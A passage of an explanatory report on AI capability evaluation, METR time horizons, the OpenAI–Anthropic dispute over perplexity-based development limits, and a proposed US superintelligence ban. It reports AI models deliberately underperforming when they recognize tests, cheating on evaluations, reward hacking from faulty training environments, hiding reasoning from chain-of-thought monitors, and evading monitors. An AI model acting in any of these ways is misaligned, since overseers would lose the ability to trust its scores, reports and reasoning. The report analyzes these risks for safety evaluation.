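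Even careful elicitation gives only a lower limit on ability, since an attacker can spend months looking for better prompts or tools.

### Repeating the runs

A single run can hide large differences in reliability. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each attempted the same 25 solvable engineering problems three times. The margins of error on their first scores overlapped, but Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them every time. The researchers also repeated two comparisons between older and newer models about a day later, and only one of the differences held up.

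*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four, and each family tests the same skill with small changes, for example to the wording or the objects. The researchers ran 18 models on the exam.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated runs and related prompts, they averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text. A model that operates a computer through the screen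 could therefore fail at a long job because it misread one button.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

### Best and worst performance

Evaluators can also run each task several times to measure the share of tasks a model completes at least once and the share it completes every time. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models completed every task at least once in four tries. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

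The choice between these measures depends on the danger. An attacker who uses a model to search for a flaw in a copied program can run the model a thousand times in private and needs only one success, so the model's best performance matters. A system that tries to avoid its monitors for months may be shut down after one visible mistake, so its worst performance matters. An average score would understate the danger in the first case and overstate it in the second.

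The average also doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares that pattern, assuming a 50% success rate on the mixed tasks, with a model that has an independent 50% chance on every task.

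| Result | Independent 50% chance on every task | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in six runs | 98% | 66% |
| Success on all six runs | 2% | 34% |

With GPT-5's pattern, an attacker gains much less from repeated attempts than if the attempts were independent. But if a long project needs only kinds of task that the system always completes, the system will finish it far more often than you would expect from its average success rate. Evaluators should therefore publish the result of every run so that others can calculate whichever measure fits the danger.

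### METR's time horizon

Percentages also depend on how hard the tasks are, so METR measures difficulty by how long each task takes a person. It publishes the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon, and a second horizon for 80%. Neither measures how long the model itself works. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

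Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 for its original tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 2.4 hours and a 99% chance of finishing one of less than four minutes. The 50% horizon is more useful for judging what a system might achieve with several attempts than whether it can work unattended. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

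In February 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR needs tasks that a model fails to place an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the collection. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that for the longest tasks METR had more often guessed how long humans take instead of measuring it.

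METR had enlarged the collection only weeks earlier, from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the main estimate to 2.3 times. But for Opus 4.6, the upper limit was 5.5 times the main estimate.

The choice of curve also adds uncertainty. In a March note on its assumptions, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, reducing 12 hours to about eight. Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily each time task length is multiplied by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from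 30 minutes to five hours.

### When the tasks are too easy or too tidy

*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours by May 2026. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours on that collection of tasks is unreliable. Longer tasks would help but are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

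Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. It adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI tests, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

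Other groups are also building harder tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, in which a model can spend weeks rebuilding a program from scratch. The best score by July was 56%. EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience by having them play the same complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI found little evidence that they did. The same model might therefore do well at coding but poorly at long-term learning.

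Results on real work suggest that tidy tasks make models look more capable than they are. OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of only a few hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate AI's ability to do real research.

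The gap is real, but the two sets of hours are not directly comparable. METR's testers come to each task with little background, so a job that takes them eight hours might take an employee much less. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that METR's original tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 on its messiness scale, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. For a breadth threshold, evaluators would need a separate time horizon for each domain. They could not use one in some domains, because the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether a model will succeed.

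### Faulty questions and familiar answers

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the questions caused this slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

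They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82. In one, the automatic test required a function whose name the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the software correctly and still fail unless it guessed the name. A model that solved every problem on the benchmark except those 82 would score about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could reach through ability alone.

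Models could pass some of the faulty problems because the answers were in their training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce details of problems or solutions from training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning mentioned a setting that appeared in the software's release notes but not in the problem.

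Faulty tests make models look weaker and familiar answers make them look stronger, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Faulty tests are more dangerous for safety decisions because they can hide an ability. Familiar answers are more likely to cause a false alarm, though they can also push scores so close to the benchmark's maximum that real progress no longer shows. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks that trained reviewers grade holistically. These tasks cost more and are harder for outsiders to check.

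### When a model recognizes a test

Models can sometimes recognize a test, perhaps because its instructions are unusually neat or the situation looks artificial. A model could then deliberately perform below its ability, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score would trigger. This makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one. If evaluators have ruled out cheating and answers the model had already seen, solving a hard problem shows that it has the ability, while a failure could mean that it lacks the ability, had poor tools or held back.

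When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how far the evidence could be trusted. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back. The same review found many cases of cheating, which can make a score too high. Reviewing written reasoning works only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

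A safety case that depends on a low score needs other evidence as well. Evaluators could check whether the model does better when they disguise the test as ordinary work, or after some further training on similar tasks. A sharp rise would suggest that the first score understated the model's ability, whatever the reason.

### Ten uncertain verdicts

Suppose evaluators correctly judge whether a system has reached the human standard in any one domain with probability 0.9. If there are ten domains and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is

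0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

On average, one of the ten verdicts will be wrong, and nobody will know which. How this affects the final decision depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. The table shows the chance that evaluators will announce that a system has crossed the threshold, under a strict rule and under one that requires any seven domains.

| Domains the system has really reached | All ten required | Any seven required |
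|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99% |
| 9 | 4% | 95% |
| 7 | Less than 0.1% | 58% |
| 6 | Less than 0.1% | 20% |

Under the strict rule, evaluators would miss about two in three systems that match people in all ten domains. The seven-domain rule would almost never miss such a system, but it is unreliable for systems that match people in about seven domains.

Repeating the tests can help. If evaluators made three independent judgments in each domain and took the majority, each verdict would be right 97.2% of the time, and the chance that all ten verdicts were correct would rise to 75%. The judgments would not be independent if evaluators asked the same faulty question or used the same poor tools each time, because they would repeat the same error.

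Evaluators also need a third verdict for inconclusive results. Suppose the human standard for software is a project that takes a professional 40 hours, and a system must have at least a 50% chance of completing it. The tests would not show whether Claude Opus 4.6 meets this standard, because although its 12-hour estimate is well below 40, the range of 5 to 66 hours includes it. Since a safety decision should count an uncertain domain as reached, Opus 4.6 would be treated as meeting the software standard for now. A developer that disagreed could pay for longer test tasks, which would narrow the range.

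## Using text prediction as a single measure for limits on AI

Testing a system in ten domains takes weeks, and even the hardest tasks soon become too easy for new models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing limits on AI development mainly on how well a model predicts text, which developers already track. He made the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published along with figures for its own models. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures and argued that text prediction would be a poor basis for limits.

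### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To measure how well it learned, researchers give it text that they kept out of the training data. They record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

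Perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Lower is better for both.

Suppose the text is one line of a program, "return total + tax", and each word or symbol is a token.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| + | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| tax | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The last column adds up to 3.22, so the loss is 3.22 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80 and the perplexity is about 2.2. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If the model had given "total" a probability of 0.50, the loss would have been 0.63 and the perplexity 1.9.

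Pachocki calls such a model a compressor, because prediction and compression are equivalent. An ideal compression program stores a token with predicted probability p in −log₂ p bits, so a token takes two bits if its probability is 0.25 and one bit if it is 0.50. A model that predicts a text better can therefore store it in less space.

Small changes in loss can have large effects over a long text. A model with a loss of L per token gives a typical passage of N tokens a probability of e^(−NL). If the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, a typical ten-token passage becomes ten times as probable, and a 100-token passage about ten billion times as probable. Many tasks require a long series of correct steps, though rarely an exact passage, so a gradual fall in loss could lead to a sudden gain in ability.

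### Pachocki's case for a shared measure

OpenAI measures loss on a held-out part of its own code. Pachocki matches several loss values with abilities that appeared at about those values. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, as in the example.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step written reasoning |
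| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | New abilities in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before it got the results at 0.76. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. He argues that new abilities have come mainly from better prediction, so a further fall in the value should produce more of them, including some that nobody is testing for. Benchmarks stay useful for less time, and GPT-4 left little room for improvement on the ones researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

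He is most concerned about AI that does research on pretraining. Deep learning has a history of simple ideas that researchers missed for years, and he thinks AI could find many of them as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

Under the proposed rule, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. No developer would cross the limit until it had reached the milestone, and they would then agree on another limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in a model's written reasoning. He does not give a number for the first limit.

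OpenAI's leadership adopted the idea. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman backed common limits the same day. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations.

### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

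Different companies' loss figures are hard to compare, because the companies use different test texts and training data. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a line into three tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another's splits it into four with an average of 0.6. The total loss is 2.4 for both, so the models predict the line equally well, even though the second has a lower average.

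Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text and splitting it the same way. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, whom thezvi quotes, suggested that other companies might divide the total by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. That would give both models in the example the same score.

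Counting bytes would not remove the effect of training data. A model that has seen a lot of code similar to OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code well, whatever else it can do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and data from different years. They compared the models on ten benchmarks because comparing loss on a fixed text would not have been fair. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of the largest models, most progress comes from better data, and differences in data are also what make loss hardest to compare across companies.

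Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. A limit of 0.70, for example, would have no stated connection with hacking or persuasion, and a company would have to rely on past patterns to explain why it had stopped there.

Perplexity also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as written reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart. On the ten-domain definition of AGI, even the earlier GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress.

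The last weakness is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice of a name, so no model can reach zero. For OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the remaining avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss were 0.60, but only about a ninth if it were 0.20. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach this floor. If he is right, limits spaced 0.05 apart would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

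### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but gives three reasons not to base a limit on it.

First, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, gives the figures below. The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The two companies' losses are not comparable.

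| Developer | Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
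| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the AECI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet improved by more than ten points over three generations with almost no change in loss.

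These examples are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone. But they come from the period when developers first trained models to reason at length, and so made large gains from reinforcement learning in a short time. The seven Anthropic models from Fable 5 onward rank in the same order by loss and by AECI, except for one neighboring pair, Opus 5.5 and the August model. Loss may therefore track ability fairly well while training methods change slowly and fail when someone finds a new way to use a pretrained model, and a limit has to work in both situations.

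The AECI and the loss are only loosely related, even among the recent models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the AECI rose 4.7 points while the loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the AECI rose 4.8 points while the loss fell by 0.011.

### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Companies usually want to look good on a test, but a company near a limit on loss would want its model to look bad. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model:

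- changing how quickly the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, falls near the end of pretraining
- adding other goals to the training besides predicting the next token
- using a different method of generating text, such as diffusion, which does not train the model on next-token prediction
- letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data

A developer would not have to cheat deliberately. Each choice that raised its model's loss could have an ordinary technical reason, and a company subject to a limit would have less reason to avoid such choices. Customers buy the finished model, so a worse loss would not reduce the company's sales.

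Kaplan thinks that a score for the finished model, such as the ECI, would be harder to manipulate, because a company would have to make its product worse or misreport the results. This probably understates the problem, since a company could also test its model with poor tools or low reasoning effort, which greatly lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Still, independent evaluators could repeat the test with better settings, whereas an outsider would need access to the training process to find out why a loss was high.

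### A push toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan also argues that limiting pretraining would encourage developers to take a small, cheap pretrained model and improve it with much more reinforcement learning. They might also move some next-token training into this later stage, where it would not count toward the limit. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules for this stage. If a scoring rule rewards the wrong behavior, intensive training can teach the model to pursue the score by any means. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic linked some of its recent safety incidents to faulty environments.

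As evidence that strong pretraining is safer, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. Automated audits scored each model for misaligned behavior, with lower scores being better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the scores, from smallest model to largest, as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

The comparison is suggestive but does not test the objection directly, because it varies the size of the pretrained model, while the objection is about using more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also notes that Fable 5.2, the largest of the four models, was the best at recognizing tests, so it may have looked safest because it recognized that it was being tested.

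Pachocki has reason to worry about pretraining in particular, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he replies that developers can also build stronger monitors from stronger pretrained models. Those monitors would have to detect misbehavior from a model's actions when its written reasoning no longer revealed it.

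Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which stage adds more danger. OpenAI's limit targets the right stage if stronger pretraining mainly helps models hide their reasoning, but it could make matters worse if the bad behavior comes mainly from reinforcement learning. Neither company has published an experiment that compares two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and little reinforcement learning and the other with weak pretraining and a lot of reinforcement learning.

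Some of Kaplan's criticism applies to a simpler rule than the one OpenAI proposed, since Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". But Pachocki did not specify the other measurements, which would have to detect every gain in ability that loss does not reflect.

A limit would not stop research either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The first model they trained after reaching the milestone might then far exceed the limit and have abilities the milestone was not meant to cover.

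### How quickly the next abilities could arrive

OpenAI's figures also show that developers may have little time to agree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly four to ten times, and reports that the ECI did not accelerate by a similar amount.

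The internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching those losses would take about 17 and 28 months. The time left to set a limit before the next group of abilities appears therefore depends on whether the faster rate lasts.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that METR's analysis did not include. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, and then released several improvements together in a model from around March 2026. Greg Brockman described that model as two years of research coming to fruition. If this is right, the sharp fall was partly OpenAI catching up, and the rate could slow again once it has used the stored improvements. Pachocki's own account is similar, since he attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research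 and investment in computing. He adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models, and that part could continue to grow.

Anthropic's figures give some support to gw. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate but far from seven times. The comparison is rough because it uses only a few points and Anthropic's curve was flat for part of 2024 and early 2025. Still, if AI research assistants were the main cause of OpenAI's acceleration, we might expect a similar change at Anthropic, whose staff also rely heavily on them.

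Measurement could also account for some of the change. thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact. thezvi also reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. A missing correction would affect the comparison with the oldest models more than it would affect the fall during 2026.

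### Warning without a list of abilities

The best argument for tracking loss is that developers can measure it before anyone knows what to test for. A large fall in loss is a reason to look for new abilities of any kind, while a benchmark for hacking covers only abilities that its designers foresaw. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, when they can still decide not to continue.

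The warning's reliability is uncertain. In thezvi, Mowshowitz doubts that the results at 0.76 prove that lower loss caused the gain in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. A handful of models from one company is too small a sample to separate the two explanations. The warning also lacks detail. The newsletter quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki says the same of the abilities he expects next.

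Loss is too coarse to serve as a breadth threshold, because it doesn't measure ability in each domain or compare it with human ability. Researchers could measure how well people guess the next token of a program, but matching them would not show that a model could plan a project or win an argument. Two models with the same loss could also be trained with different reinforcement learning, so that one might reach human level in persuasion but not in planning while the other did the reverse.

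Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model and of whether it can escape monitoring, and with records of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to 机器之心, he would also make developers wait some days before using a new model for AI research and have independent evaluators work inside each company, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to allow. Anthropic does not object to slowing pretraining as such. On November 30 Amodei said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

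A simple version would require a developer to run a full set of domain tests whenever its model's loss fell by a set amount, such as 0.02, below that of the last model it had fully tested. OpenAI's internal model, at 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, would have triggered the tests. The step from GPT-4o to o3 would not have, because the loss fell by only 0.002. If a rise of five points on the AECI also triggered the tests, the developer would have had to test both o1 and o3. Loss can trigger tests before reinforcement learning starts, but the AECI can do so only after some of that training is complete, so developers would need to measure the AECI during reinforcement learning as well as at the end.

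## Writing the threshold into law

Developers who agree on a limit among themselves can settle doubtful cases by talking, but a criminal law has to define beforehand what companies may not build, clearly enough for a court to decide whether they built it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, includes a breadth threshold in its definition of superintelligence.

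### Three grounds for a ban

The Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from September 3, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

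The bill also lists six warning signs, each of which it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen explains in the magazine Reason that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them.

### "Match or exceed", or only "exceeds"

The sponsors have described the breadth test in different ways. Their September 23 release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The earlier summary uses the phrases "match or exceed" and "a broad range" instead.

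A law against AI that "matches" people would ban AGI. If the law covered only AI that exceeds people, a company could still build AGI, as long as it went no further.

Suppose a system is tested in ten domains and is clearly better than people in four, about level with them in three and worse in three. The September 3 wording would ban it because it matches or exceeds people in seven domains, which most readers would call a broad range. The September 23 wording would not ban it because the system exceeds people in only four.

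The difference also affects what a prosecutor has to prove. If the human standard is 70 points and testers can say only that a system's true score is between 66 and 76, they can argue that the system matches people but cannot show that it exceeds them. As systems approach the human standard, many of their test results will have ranges that include it.

"Most domains" has the advantage of setting the threshold at more than half of the domains. But a court can't apply it without an official list, because splitting mathematics into three domains or merging it with science could change whether a system reaches human level in most of them. "A broad range" needs no complete list, so a prosecutor could choose a dozen varied domains and ignore the rest. Neither wording specifies which people to compare the system with.

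### Applying the breadth test to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The table applies four readings of the breadth test to it, using results from earlier sections.

| Reading | Does the model cross? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a typical adult in a broad range of domains | Almost certainly | By August, the best models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge and probably the average adult on unfamiliar puzzles |
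| Exceeds a typical adult in most domains | Depends on the list | It would do well on a list of knowledge and reasoning, and worse on one weighted toward vision and long-term memory |
| Matches a competent professional in most domains | Probably not | It did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
| Exceeds the best expert in most domains | No | It falls short of the easier professional standard |

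OpenAI would not be helped in court by its system's failures at laundry and dishwashing, because the definition covers only cognitive performance. The choice of comparison group would decide the case, and a company should not have to guess which group a court will use when the penalty is prison.

Executives' statements could also become evidence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could quote him under the "match or exceed" wording, although his remark was an opinion and not a measurement. If the bill passed, executives would probably stop making such remarks.

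### What counts as an easy modification

The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" covers abilities that a test of the finished product would miss. A customer could turn an expert adviser into an agent by adding software, and better software alone greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A law based on the lower score would not account for what users could soon make the model do.

But "easily" is vague. A large company could easily make a $2 million modification that most hobbyists couldn't afford. On a broad reading, a model that had only been pretrained would already be illegal if the developer's usual reinforcement learning would take it past the threshold.

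A drafter could replace "easily" with a number. European Commission guidelines from 2025 do this for the related question of when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original provider's duties. Their indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original. A ban would need a much lower figure, and a separate rule for new tools and instructions, which use no training computation.

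### Testing for the power to overthrow people

The power test measures danger more directly than the breadth test does. It would cover a system with extreme skill at strategy and persuasion even if it had no long-term memory, and it would exempt a system that matched typical adults in every school subject but couldn't threaten anyone.

It would be hard to prove that a system meets a legal definition of superintelligence based on the ability to take over a country, because nobody can safely let it try. Evaluators would have to test the abilities that a takeover needs, or run a simulation, and then argue about whether success there would carry over to the real world. The result would also depend on how well the country was defended. A system able to disable a country's power grid in 2026 might be unable to do so in 2028, after engineers had fixed the flaws it relied on, and so might no longer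 legally count as a superintelligence even though the system itself hadn't changed.

In the September 3 summary, this test includes "undermining" the government, which a propaganda tool under human direction might do. The September 23 release mentions only overthrowing it.

The earlier version refers to "AI systems" and the later one to "an AI", which matters for Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of ordinary workers. No single copy of such a model could overpower humanity, so a court that tested one copy would find it legal. Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. A drafter who wanted to cover groups of copies would have to specify how many to count, and whether copies that work for different customers belong to one system.

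### Any one of six precursors

The six precursor characteristics include the capacity to

- "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development"
- get around restrictions and hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions.

In the schema, this part of the bill has k = 1, as do the separate thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. It would therefore cover a specialized biological model that any breadth test would miss.

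It would also make the breadth test mostly redundant. Almost any system that matched people across many domains could deceive somebody, so the precursor list would already ban it. A prosecutor in a case against GPT-6.2 Astra could use OpenAI's own ratings of the model's dangerous abilities without raising the question of breadth.

The list could also cover harmless systems, such as poker programs, which have to deceive people by bluffing. The bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a court might use that phrase to exempt a poker program. The court would then have to decide which kinds of deception could lead to superintelligence, and researchers have no agreed test for that.

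With so many ways to break the law, false alarms add up. Suppose a harmless system faces eight tests (breadth, power and the six precursors), and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding against it. The chance of at least one wrong finding is

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34

### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Schlangen argues that it would, and cites the sponsors' statement when they introduced the bill that existing models could hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the precursor list. Schlangen accepts that it is debatable whether the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

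The argument about research is weaker than it looks, because the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research. A court could read that as the whole process, and Epoch AI found that leading models could not carry out a whole research project alone. The argument about hacking is much stronger, because OpenAI itself has concluded that its models reach the critical level. One clear precursor is enough, so Schlangen's conclusion holds even if today's models do not automate research.

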